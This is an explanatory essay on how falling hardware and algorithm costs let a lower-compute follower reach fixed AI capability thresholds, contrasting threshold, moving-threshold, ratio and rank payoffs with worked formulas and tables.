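# Fixed capability thresholds and why cheaper access to them can outweigh a rival's relative compute lead

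## What a compute lead is and how a capability gets cheaper

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems. It comes mainly from chips, along with the data centres and software that let thousands of chips work as one machine. A company or state (the leader) has a compute lead over a rival (the follower) when it has more compute. The compute ratio, which is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, measures the size of the lead.

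Such ratios can be large. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of its Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research group Epoch AI. Despite this gap, Zhipu released a model in June 2026, GLM-5.2, that scored close to recent Claude models on hacking tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic had released those Claude models only four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

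A tenfold spending gap is unlikely to have closed in half a year, but the follower did not need it to close. The price of a given ability has been falling for both sides, and the ratio of their budgets does not measure that price. A follower can therefore gain the ability that the leader hoped to keep to itself while the leader still has ten times as much compute.

### Where the computing power goes and what lowers the bill

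Training is the stage at which a model learns to recognise patterns and make predictions by processing very large collections of text, images or other data. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) describes it as often the most compute-intensive part of building a model. Inference is the running of the finished model, whether to answer a user or to carry out a step of an automated task. Developers can also spend extra compute on inference to get better answers from the same model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A leader can therefore use its compute advantage to train a more capable model, or to run many more copies of one that both sides have. Epoch AI estimates that most compute spending at AI companies goes to a third use, experiments to find out which methods work.

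Better chips lower the cost of computation. Hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, which Epoch AI converts to a doubling every 1.7 years.

Better methods lower the cost of a capability faster. Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers find better model designs, training procedures or data, so that a developer needs less compute to reach a given performance. Nobody knows the rate precisely, so a conclusion that holds at ten times a year but fails at three is not safe. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, cite estimates of three to six times a year for training. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range from 3 to 60. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true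 rate is between 2 and 50, and cautions that much of the gain may come from data rather than algorithms.

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer whose algorithms have become three times as efficient is in much the same position as one with the old algorithms and three times the chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of effective compute by multiplying three growth factors: 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

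To calculate how quickly a follower's access gets cheaper, we leave the investment term out of that product. More spending gives the leader more effective compute, but it doesn't lower the cost of a given capability. Only the hardware and algorithm terms do that, by a factor of 1.5 × 3, or 4.5, a year. Genewein and colleagues use a cautious factor of 4 a year for the cost of running a fixed workload. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the prices customers pay for a given benchmark score have fallen faster, by a factor of five to ten a year, though market forces account for part of that drop.

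### Performance as a function of investment

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, turned these ideas into a small formal model. An actor invests *i* dollars in training compute. At current chip prices the money buys a budget of so many operations, and current algorithms turn those operations into a model with performance *p*, where performance means something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a test set. Joining the two steps makes performance a function of investment:

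*p* = *f*(*i*)

The function *f* rises with *i*, since a bigger budget produces a better model. It also shifts over time as chips and algorithms improve, so any given investment yields a higher *p* next year than this year.

On a graph of performance against investment, efficiency gains move the curve up and to the left. The leftward shift is the access effect, meaning that a given performance takes less investment than before. The upward shift is the performance effect, meaning that a given investment yields more performance. Both terms come from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe's *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which is about data rather than money. They asked whether algorithms that learn from fewer examples would help small firms compete with data-rich ones, and concluded that this was only partly right, because the large firms' systems would improve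 too. Both effects appear in measurements of language models. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), later models match earlier ones with less training compute, and among models with nearly equal compute the median gain is around 0.4 points a year on the paper's own capability scale.

The access effect is easiest to see in tasks the field mastered long ago. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues also report that hardware price-performance doubled about every two years, while better software halved the compute required for this accuracy every nine months. Over four years, better hardware alone would have cut the price by a factor of 4, and better software alone by a factor of about 40. Together they account for a factor of about 160, close to the actual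 200-fold fall.

Language models have a similar history. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000, and by January 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy could beat its score for about $73 (Willison, 2026). The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Both cases involve small models and well-studied tasks, and a frontier capability may not get cheaper at the same pace.

### Three actors and one capability

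Pilz and colleagues follow three kinds of actor through several rounds of efficiency gains: a large compute investor that pushes the frontier forward, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and a compute-limited actor such as an academic group or an individual. A model acquires a "Capability X" that people care about when its performance reaches a certain level. Their diagram has no numbers, so those in the table are invented. Training a model with X costs $1 billion at the start, and the price falls tenfold in each period, while the three actors' budgets stay at $100 million, $10 million and $1 million. The last three columns show what each budget is worth at the starting prices.

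| Period | Cost of reaching X | Large investor ($100 million) | Secondary actor ($10 million) | Small group ($1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| 1 | $100 million | $1 billion: reaches X | $100 million | $10 million |
| 2 | $10 million | $10 billion | $1 billion: reaches X | $100 million |
| 3 | $1 million | $100 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion: reaches X |

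In period 1, only the large investor has X. The secondary actor gets it one period later, and then the small group does. Their budgets are in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1 in every row. By the time the small group can reach X, the large investor is training with the equivalent of $100 billion and has presumably found capabilities that nobody else has. Heim and Pilz describe this pattern in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, where the leader already has a more dangerous capability Y when the secondary actor reaches a dangerous capability X. They call the time between a leader's discovery and its spread to many others the critical period. The corresponding interval between one leader and one follower is the lag.

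The leader stays ahead because everyone trains on the same curve, and at every date whoever spends more gets more performance. Tucker and colleagues make the same point about data, where a gain that all actors share doesn't change their rank order. But the leader is no longer the only actor that can reach X. If the access effect went far enough, it would defeat any control that relies on monitoring large clusters of chips. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, in which one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

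The ratio in the table stays constant only if efficiency gains multiply everyone's effective compute by the same factor. Tucker and colleagues also considered gains that add a fixed amount. If a leader with ten units and a follower with one each received five more, the ratio would drop from 10 to 2.5. Real gains may instead widen the ratio. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a training budget of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at a budget thirty times larger. If the leader trains at the larger scale and the follower at the smaller, switching to the transformer widens their thirtyfold gap in effective compute to more than a hundredfold. But the follower's effective compute still grows by a factor of 6.3, which brings some new capabilities within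 its reach.

### What the model assumes

The model assumes that every actor's spending stays constant, that all actors share equally in efficiency gains, and that each has only the models it trains itself. None of these assumptions holds in practice, and they skew the model's results in different directions. Pilz and colleagues relax them later in their paper.

Spending is growing quickly. The cost of training frontier models grows about 3.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A leader that spends like this reaches each new capability sooner and increases the ratio, which lengthens the lag. But it does not make X more expensive for the follower, whose arrival date depends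 on the price of X and its own budget. If that budget also grows, the follower arrives earlier than a table with fixed budgets shows.

Efficiency gains are not shared equally, which holds followers back. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Companies such as Google and Amazon design their own chips, which their internal teams probably get earlier and more cheaply than outsiders do. If a follower has to rediscover what the leader keeps secret, its cost of reaching a given capability falls more slowly than the leader's. For someone who wants to delay a rival, how unequally these gains are shared matters more than how much the leader spends.

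Assuming that actors have only their own models overstates the leader's advantage. Followers can also pay for access to a stronger model, download one whose developer has published its parameters, train their own model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), or steal one. Any of these can give a follower X before it can afford to train a model with X itself.

Despite these departures, events have roughly followed the model's pattern, in which the leader stays ahead and the follower reaches the same capabilities later. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The index does not show how much of the follower's progress came from cheaper training, from copying, or from a larger budget.

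### When arrival is enough

How much it matters that the follower reaches an ability depends on what that ability is worth when a rival has a better one. A fixed threshold is a level of ability whose strategic value depends on reaching it, regardless of what the rival has. Tucker and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which have no mass market until they drive well enough and are very valuable once they do. A country with self-driving lorries benefits from them even if a neighbouring country's lorries drive better. In zero-sum competition such as high-speed trading, by contrast, a slightly better rival can take most of the gain.

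Pilz and colleagues use the phrase "performance threshold" for the way some abilities, such as three-digit addition, appear over a small increase in training compute. A fixed threshold can exist even when an ability improves smoothly, because the ability may be worth little below a certain level and a lot above it. Nor does a fixed threshold require a ceiling on performance. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, and on such a task followers catch up because the leader has little room left to improve. A follower that reaches a fixed threshold has an ability that keeps its value even if the leader goes on improving indefinitely.

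Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to face less competition, or to hold a monopoly, between when a new capability first appears and when it spreads. For a fixed threshold, the leader's advantage lasts until the follower reaches it, unless the leader uses the time to do something the follower cannot later undo.

Three abilities are serious candidates for such a threshold in a rivalry over AI: doing paid work well enough to be worth its cost, attacking computer networks, and automating AI research. The same five questions apply to each, in order. The first is whether the payoff comes from reaching the level or only from relative strength, because if only relative strength counts, the follower's arrival changes little. If reaching the level does count, the second question is when the follower will cross it, which can be estimated from the price of the ability and the follower's means.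 The third is how much work each side's AI can do. This depends on how many chips each side has to run its models, so the compute ratio matters again even after both have crossed. The fourth is what the follower can defend with the AI it has against a leader with better AI. The last is whether to lengthen the lag, prepare for its end, or spend the money elsewhere.

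## Deciding whether a threshold or a ratio is what counts

The value of an ability can depend on whether it passes a threshold, on its ratio to a rival's ability, or on its rank among competitors. Beating human players at chess depends only on passing a threshold. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so someone who wants only that would gain nothing from a supercomputer.

With a ratio payoff, each side's return depends on how much stronger it is than its opponent. Lawsuits and election campaigns often work like this. A party that outspends its opponent two to one improves its chances without guaranteeing a win, and if both sides then double their budgets, their chances stay about the same. With a rank payoff, only the top competitor gets a return. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a government contract that goes to the best-scoring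 model, so a runner-up that scores 99.90 per cent against the winner's 99.91 gets nothing.

Efficiency gains that both sides share can help a follower reach a fixed threshold, but they don't improve its position in a contest decided by ratio or rank. Researchers at MIT first argued that big spenders would lose most of their advantage in AI. A year later, they argued that this depends on which measure of ability one cares about.

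### The argument that small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compared two developers. One always has $1,000 to spend on training a model. The other starts with $1,000 too, but its budget grows about 3.6-fold every year. The comparison uses loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, so lower is better. Earlier research on language models supplied a formula for the loss of a model trained with *C* operations:

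loss = 1070 × *C*^−0.155 + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make some errors. Gundlach and colleagues assume that hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by 2.8. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold each year on an unchanged budget, while the big developer's grows 14-fold. Their formula gives these gaps:

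| Years from the start | Big developer's budget, as a multiple of the small one's | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after 3.3 years and then narrows, even though the budgets keep diverging. The big developer gets close to the floor early and has little left to gain, while the small one is still improving quickly. By year 20 the big developer would be spending about as much as the whole world economy produces, so the last row is only an illustration. But if the big developer's budget grew more slowly, the gap would be even smaller.

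The timing of the peak is less certain than the overall pattern, in which the gap grows and then closes. If the exponent relating loss to compute is 0.057, as an older estimate has it, instead of 0.155, the gap takes about ten years to peak. For a government or company worried about the next five years, the timing could matter more than the eventual convergence.

People who only run models catch up faster than people who train them. Gundlach and colleagues consider a user who can pay a hundred-millionth of a dollar per token. If running costs fall tenfold, this user can afford to run a model ten times larger, which normally takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. The gap disappears once the user can afford to run the best model, provided its owner makes it available.

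It is harder to say how much a small gap in loss matters. In a 2026 research brief on the paper, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy concluded that users will find it increasingly difficult to tell cheap models from expensive ones. The paper's own formula supports a weaker conclusion. It gives the number of tokens an ideal observer needs to tell, with 95 per cent reliability, which of two models predicts text better. At the widest gap in the table, the observer needs about 13 tokens. After twenty years, the observer needs about 220, still less than a page. A human reader would need more, but the two models would still differ.

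Gundlach and colleagues concluded that money alone may not buy a lasting advantage. They made an exception for competitive settings, where one side looks for situations the other handles badly and a small difference in performance can decide who wins. They were also unsure whether their conclusion holds for models that learn from data they generate themselves, because such models can go beyond imitating human text.

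### Meek and mighty measures

The 2026 paper, which has the same three researchers among its five authors, treats the result about loss as one case of a general rule. Let *P*(*C*) be the score that a model gets with effective compute *C*. The score must change smoothly and never fall as compute grows. Both sides start from the same effective compute, *C*₀. The leader's then grows by a factor *b* each year and the follower's by a smaller factor *a*, which is still greater than 1. After *t* years the gap between them is

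*P*(*b*^*t* × *C*₀) − *P*(*a*^*t* × *C*₀)

A measure is meek if this gap eventually shrinks to zero whatever the two growth factors are, and mighty otherwise. A measure can be mighty even if the gap only stays constant.

The first theorem is that every measure with an upper limit is meek. Both sides' effective compute grows without end, so both scores climb towards the same limit. Once the follower is within one point of it, the leader cannot be more than one point ahead. The theorem also covers loss, because it has a floor, and any test marked out of 100.

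The proof depends on the follower's effective compute continuing to grow. Secrecy or a shortage of chips can slow that growth and postpone convergence for years, which is why Fogelson and colleagues describe export controls as a delay when the measure that matters is meek. The follower would stay behind permanently only if the growth stopped altogether.

A measure without an upper limit can be meek or mighty, depending on how its growth compares with the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, log log *C*. It is meek if it grows more slowly than this and mighty if it grows at least as fast, as long as its growth eventually settles into a steady pattern. To see why, suppose the follower's effective compute grows fourfold a year and the leader's sixteenfold. After ten years they have about 10^6 and 10^12 times what they started with, and after twenty years about 10^12 and 10^24.

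| Measure (logarithms to base 10) | Gap after 10 years | Gap after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| log *C* | 12 − 6 = 6 | 24 − 12 = 12 |
| log log *C* | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Square root of log log *C* | 0.157 | 0.136 |

Taking the logarithm once makes the leader's figure always twice the follower's, and taking it again makes the difference between them constant. Any function that grows more slowly than this double logarithm will shrink the difference towards zero, though the last row shows how long this can take.

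In practice, a measure is meek if it has a ceiling and almost certainly mighty if it doesn't. A measure without a ceiling could be meek only if it rose by less and less each time a developer squared its compute, and hardly any measure in practical use grows that slowly.

These theorems assume that the leader's spending grows faster indefinitely, so the compute ratio keeps widening. If the ratio stays at 10 to 1, the same reasoning applies with one fewer logarithm, so the gap stays constant on a measure that rises in step with log *C* and closes on one that rises more slowly. Scales that combine many benchmarks tend to rise roughly in step with log *C*, so a leader that keeps the same ratio should stay the same number of points ahead on them.

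### One ability, opposite verdicts

The classification applies to measures, and one ability can have several. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reports the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. This "time horizon" has no upper limit. The success rate on tasks of one particular length stops at 100 per cent. Fogelson and colleagues calculated both from a single trend. Their leader follows METR's early estimate that the horizon doubles every seven months. Their follower moves along the same path at 55 per cent of the speed, because it benefits from better chips and algorithms but never raises its budget. They start level in March 2023. The code published with the paper gives these figures:

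| Date | Leader, one-hour tasks | Follower, one-hour tasks | Leader's time horizon | Follower's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 46% | 27% | 50 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Late 2026 | 84% | 50% | 6.7 hours | 1 hour |
| Start of 2030 | 99% | 86% | 318 hours | 8 hours |

On one-hour tasks, the follower's gap grows from 19 points to 34, then shrinks to 13. Its gap in time horizon keeps growing, from half an hour to almost six hours to 310 hours. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the AI's work every few hours, wants fewer mistakes between checks, and will eventually see little difference between the two models. The other wants to hand over the longest job possible and will see a bigger difference every year.

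The dates are only illustrative, and probably too late. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. Faster growth would make the peak come earlier without changing the pattern.

One trend can produce both results when a task has many steps and a single error means failure. Suppose the follower's model has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step and the leader's has a 0.1 per cent chance. The follower's model has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and the leader's has an even chance of finishing one of 693. Their success rates on a single step differ by less than one percentage point, but the leader's model can do tasks ten times as long. If the follower later reaches an error rate of 0.1 per cent while the leader reaches 0.001 per cent, the gap on a single step falls to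 about a tenth of a point, but the leader's model can then do tasks a hundred times as long as the follower's.

Gaps on meek measures usually widen before they close, because at first neither side can do the task, then only the leader can, and later both can. For harder tasks this happens later and the gap can be larger. In the same calculation, the gap on four-hour tasks peaks at 47 points in about 2028. Someone who looked at the trend on one-hour tasks between 2025 and 2026 would conclude that the leader was pulling away for good, although the follower was about to catch up.

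Chess also provides one case where a threshold counts and one where a ratio does. In the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rate players, each player has a strength, and the chance of winning is that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. If a human champion has a strength of 1, the follower's program 100 and the leader's program 10,000, then the follower's program beats the champion 99 per cent of the time and the leader's 99.99 per cent. Measured by results against humans, the follower has nearly caught up. But when the two programs play each other, the leader's wins 99 per cent of the games because it is 100 times as strong.

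A leader's compute advantage eventually stops mattering for win rate against a fixed opponent, but it keeps mattering for strength as long as there is room to improve. Which measure matters depends on whom the follower has to beat. A follower that needs to beat humans has enough compute, but the falling cost of beating humans doesn't help one that needs to beat the leader.

### What a compute lead is worth in a contest

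Economists describe contests with a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' efforts into chances of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two families of them. One goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock and depends on the ratio of the efforts:

*p*₁ / *p*₂ = (*C*₁ / *C*₂)^*m*

Here *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the two sides' efforts, in this case their compute. The two *p*s add up to 1 and are the sides' chances of winning, or their shares of a divided prize. The exponent *m* sets how strongly the outcome responds to an advantage in resources. With a compute ratio of 10 to 1 and an exponent of 1, the odds are 10 to 1 and the leader wins 91 per cent of the time. With an exponent of 0.5, the odds drop to the square root of 10, or about 3.2 to 1, and the leader wins 76 per cent of the time.

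| Compute ratio | Leader wins, *m* = 0.5 | Leader wins, *m* = 1 | Leader wins, *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 89% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 100 to 1 | 91% | 99% | almost 100% |

As the exponent *m* rises, smaller leads become decisive. With an exponent of 20, a side with only 10 per cent more compute wins 87 per cent of the time. Hirshleifer notes that winner-takes-all contests are the limit of the formula as *m* goes to infinity. So a rank payoff is an extreme form of a ratio payoff, and real contests can fall anywhere in between.

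Board games are one of the few areas where anyone has measured the exponent for AI. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, on the strategy game Hex. A version with twice its opponent's training compute won roughly two thirds of the time. Jones compares this to a game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins, which corresponds to an exponent of 1 in the formula. A player with ten times its opponent's compute draws ten of every eleven numbers, so it wins 91 per cent of the time.

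Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a weaker effect in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. The exponent was 0.55 in both, which gives a leader with ten times the compute a 78 per cent chance of winning. They also calculated a more exact exponent for Hex from Jones's data, about 1.3, which gives the same leader a 95 per cent chance. They could not explain the difference, but suggested that the type of game or the network design might be responsible.

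No one has comparable figures for a rivalry between states or companies, so anyone using the formula should try several exponents. As the exponent rises from 0.5 to 1.3, the follower's chance of winning against a tenfold lead falls from 24 per cent to 5 per cent. Read as a market share, either figure may be enough for a worthwhile business, but both are poor odds in a single contest from which the loser cannot recover.

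With the ratio formula, the odds are the same whether the two sides have 10 units and 1 or 10 million and 1 million. Hirshleifer's other family depends on the difference between the efforts, and there the leader's odds improve as both sides grow. He uses the logistic curve

*p*₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*C*₂ − *C*₁)))

where *k* plays the part of the exponent. Take *k* = 0.04, a value from his own examples. A leader with 10 units against 1 wins 59 per cent of the time. With 100 against 10 it wins 97 per cent, although the ratio has not changed. The difference formula also leaves something to a side that makes no effort at all. In one of his examples, a side that commits nothing against an opponent's 66 units still keeps 6.7 per cent of the prize.

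Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to suit a clash on an open battlefield where both sides have full information. The difference formula suits conflicts in which the weaker side can hide, or the winner gets tired or distracted. These latter conditions guarantee a follower a small share, but it can still lose ground while the ratio between the two sides holds steady.

Some contests also have a ceiling. In all three board games, extra compute stopped helping once a program played perfectly, and two perfect players are evenly matched however much compute they used in training. Jones's program reached perfect play on a nine-by-nine Hex board in under three hours on one graphics card, but each extra row and column multiplied the compute required by about seven. A follower therefore soon reaches the ceiling on a small board, where perfect play acts as a fixed threshold, but the ceiling on a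 large board may be too far away to matter. Few conflicts outside games have a known ceiling.

### Thresholds that move

A moving threshold is a level of ability that looks fixed but rises as opponents adapt. High-speed trading is an example. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, describes research by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim on two American investments that track the same share index. The two prices move together over a minute or an hour, but not over a thousandth of a second. When one investment's price rises, a trader who reacts quickly enough can buy the other before its price catches up.

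The typical opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, while the profit from each stayed the same. A firm that could react in 50 milliseconds was fast enough in 2005 but much too slow six years later. Budish and colleagues write that the race "continually raises the bar for how fast one has to be". In 2010 a private company opened a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York that cut the transmission time from 16 milliseconds to 13, and a few years later traders were turning to microwave towers.

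Trading firms kept racing each other as speed became far cheaper. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found that races on the London market most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and that six firms accounted for over 80 per cent of the wins and losses. Cheaper speed did not open the market to slower firms, because the fast firms bought more speed too.

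Pilz and colleagues count trading, court cases and the fight for audiences as zero-sum competition, in which one side gains only what another loses. They add that the overall market can still grow. A follower might therefore earn more than before and still lose most of its direct contests with the leader.

A follower can reach a moving threshold if it moves slowly enough. Suppose the follower has a constant budget, crossing the threshold today would cost ten times that budget, and efficiency gains cut the cost of any given ability by a factor of 4.5 a year. If the threshold is fixed, the follower can afford to cross it in about a year and a half. If the effective compute required triples each year, the cost falls by a factor of only 1.5 a year, and the follower needs almost six years. If the requirement grows tenfold each year, the cost more than doubles annually, and the follower never reaches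 the threshold.

### A short test

A threshold is fixed if a follower that reached it and then stopped improving would still get the same benefit five years later, even though everyone else had kept improving. If the benefit would shrink because the people or systems the follower has to get past had adapted, the threshold is moving. If it would shrink because a rival had become stronger, the benefit always depended on the follower's capability relative to its rivals.

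| What the follower wants to do | Five years after it stops improving | Type of payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Beat any human at chess | It still wins | Fixed threshold |
| Profit from brief price differences | The opportunities close before it can react | Moving threshold |
| Win lawsuits against an opponent with better AI | It loses more often than before | Ratio |
| Win a contract reserved for the best model | It gets nothing | Rank |

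Past results can often replace a thought experiment. If a five-year-old system still does the job at its old success rate, the threshold has probably been fixed so far. This evidence is weaker when nobody has had a reason to adapt. For example, an attack method that few people use may keep working for years and then fail soon after it becomes common.

The test has to be applied to each use of an ability separately. Fogelson and colleagues note that much of the harm from some dangerous abilities may come from crossing a fixed level, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. The number of targets an attacker can hit at once and the skill to get around an active defender have no such level. A follower might therefore get the full benefit of crossing a threshold in one use of a model but lose a contest in another use of the same model.

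Even a fixed threshold can reward whoever crosses it first. Pilz and colleagues describe how an early leader can build its AI into products that customers find hard to leave, or use its first profits to grow until nobody can match its costs. A follower that later gains the same capability then can't win the market. Deciding whether the threshold is what counts therefore also means asking whether the benefit will still be there when the follower arrives.

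### Two common mistakes

When two scores converge near the top of a test, the abilities behind them have not necessarily converged, though people often assume they have. To support their argument about loss, Gundlach and colleagues compared the best cheap models with the best models overall on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, and found that the gap had shrunk quickly. This alone cannot show that the leader's advantage is disappearing, because exam scores have to converge eventually if both sides keep improving. When they compared models by size instead of price, the gap appeared constant or growing, though they considered the data inconclusive.

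A simple check is to compare failure rates instead of success rates. In the one-hour task example, the follower failed three times as often as the leader in late 2026 and twenty times as often in 2030, while the gap in success rates fell from 34 points to 13. The 13-point gap may be the better guide for someone who can easily correct a failed task, but the factor of twenty is the better guide for someone who cannot tolerate failures.

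A measure with no upper limit in theory can still have one in practice. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, so they could not distinguish between two models that both handled eight-hour tasks easily. Public tests can also make trailing models look closer to the leaders than they are, for reasons unrelated to an upper limit. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private ones.

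Percentages can make a gap look smaller than it is. ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence* reports that in March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by "just 2.7%", or 1,503 to 1,464, on Arena, a ranking based on people's choices between two models' answers. On a chess-style rating scale, only the difference between two scores is meaningful, because adding 1,000 points to every score would change the percentage without changing how often people should prefer each model. A difference of 39 points means that people should prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time, which is a narrow lead.

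The other mistake is to treat a contest as a threshold. Suppose a law firm buys an AI system that passes the bar exam, while its competitor has a better, more expensive one. The exam is a fixed threshold, and the cheaper system may be all the firm needs to draft a will or check a lease. In court, the two firms' systems work against each other, and knowing that both passed the exam doesn't help predict which side will find the better argument. The firm has caught up in the way that matters to its clients if they mostly want wills, but if they mostly want to win lawsuits, it will stay behind for as long as its competitor keeps buying better systems.

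## Calculating when a follower reaches a threshold

Suppose that a follower has effective compute *C*₀ today and that this grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years it has *C*₀ × *g*^*t*. If a fixed threshold requires effective compute *C*ₓ, setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the crossing time in years:

*t* = ln(*C*ₓ / *C*₀) / ln(*g*)

A follower that needs 100 times its present effective compute and grows tenfold a year will reach the threshold in 4.6 / 2.3 = 2 years. The requirement must be what a developer would need with today's methods. A figure that assumes next year's better algorithms would count the same progress twice, because *g* already includes it.

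The formula doesn't include the leader's compute, so the leader can change when the follower reaches the threshold only by changing how much compute the follower has or how fast that compute grows.

### The three growth factors

The growth factor *g* is the product of the yearly factors for spending, hardware and algorithms.

Leaders have recently raised their spending by a factor of 2.5 to 4 a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate a factor of 2.5 for investment in chips, while compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. A follower's budget may grow more slowly, or not grow at all, which would make its factor 1. Extra spending also takes time to add compute, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A follower due to reach the threshold sooner than that depends mostly on capacity it already has, is building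 or can rent.

Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6 times. That figure already includes gains from better chips, so it replaces both the spending and hardware factors.

Estimates of hardware improvement are close to one another, at a factor of about 1.4 to 1.5 a year. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the chips' speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the kind most used in training, doubled every 1.43 years, or grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Their prices doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

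The estimates diverge on algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares models within one family, which share a training recipe, to estimate how much extra compute alone improves their scores. It then attributes any further improvement over time to better algorithms and data. The central estimate is a factor of 6 a year, but it depends heavily on which family is used. The first two generations of Meta's Llama models give 5 and 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20.

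Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured how fast the smallest training compute used to reach each level of ability fell over time, which is closer to what a follower needs. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold, though rates for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. His overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. This catch-up rate can exceed the rate at which algorithms improve at the frontier, because followers know that the ability is possible and can use distillation to copy it. Critics replied that later models may be better tuned to the tests, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, shift some of the compute from training to inference.

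*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) implies a much lower figure. Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of published recipes and public data from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the yearly factor is about 1.9. The experiment shows what a follower could gain from public sources alone. It may understate the gains at larger scale, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some innovations help large training runs more.

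The table combines plausible values for several kinds of follower.

| Follower | Spending | Hardware | Algorithms | Yearly growth | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat budget, slow algorithms | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 | 4.5 years |
| Flat budget, moderate algorithms | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.1 years |
| Growing budget, moderate algorithms | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 11 | 1.9 years |
| Flat budget, fast algorithms | 1 | 1.5 | 10 | 15 | 1.7 years |
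| Growing budget, fast algorithms | 3.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 53 | 1.2 years |

A follower that never raises its budget can reach the threshold before one that raises it 2.5-fold every year, if algorithms improve quickly enough. The factors also influence one another. In an essay on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for cheap training, Epoch AI argues that better algorithms will probably increase spending on compute, because they make large training runs more rewarding. Spending could instead fall if demand for AI became saturated, as happened with computers after 2000.

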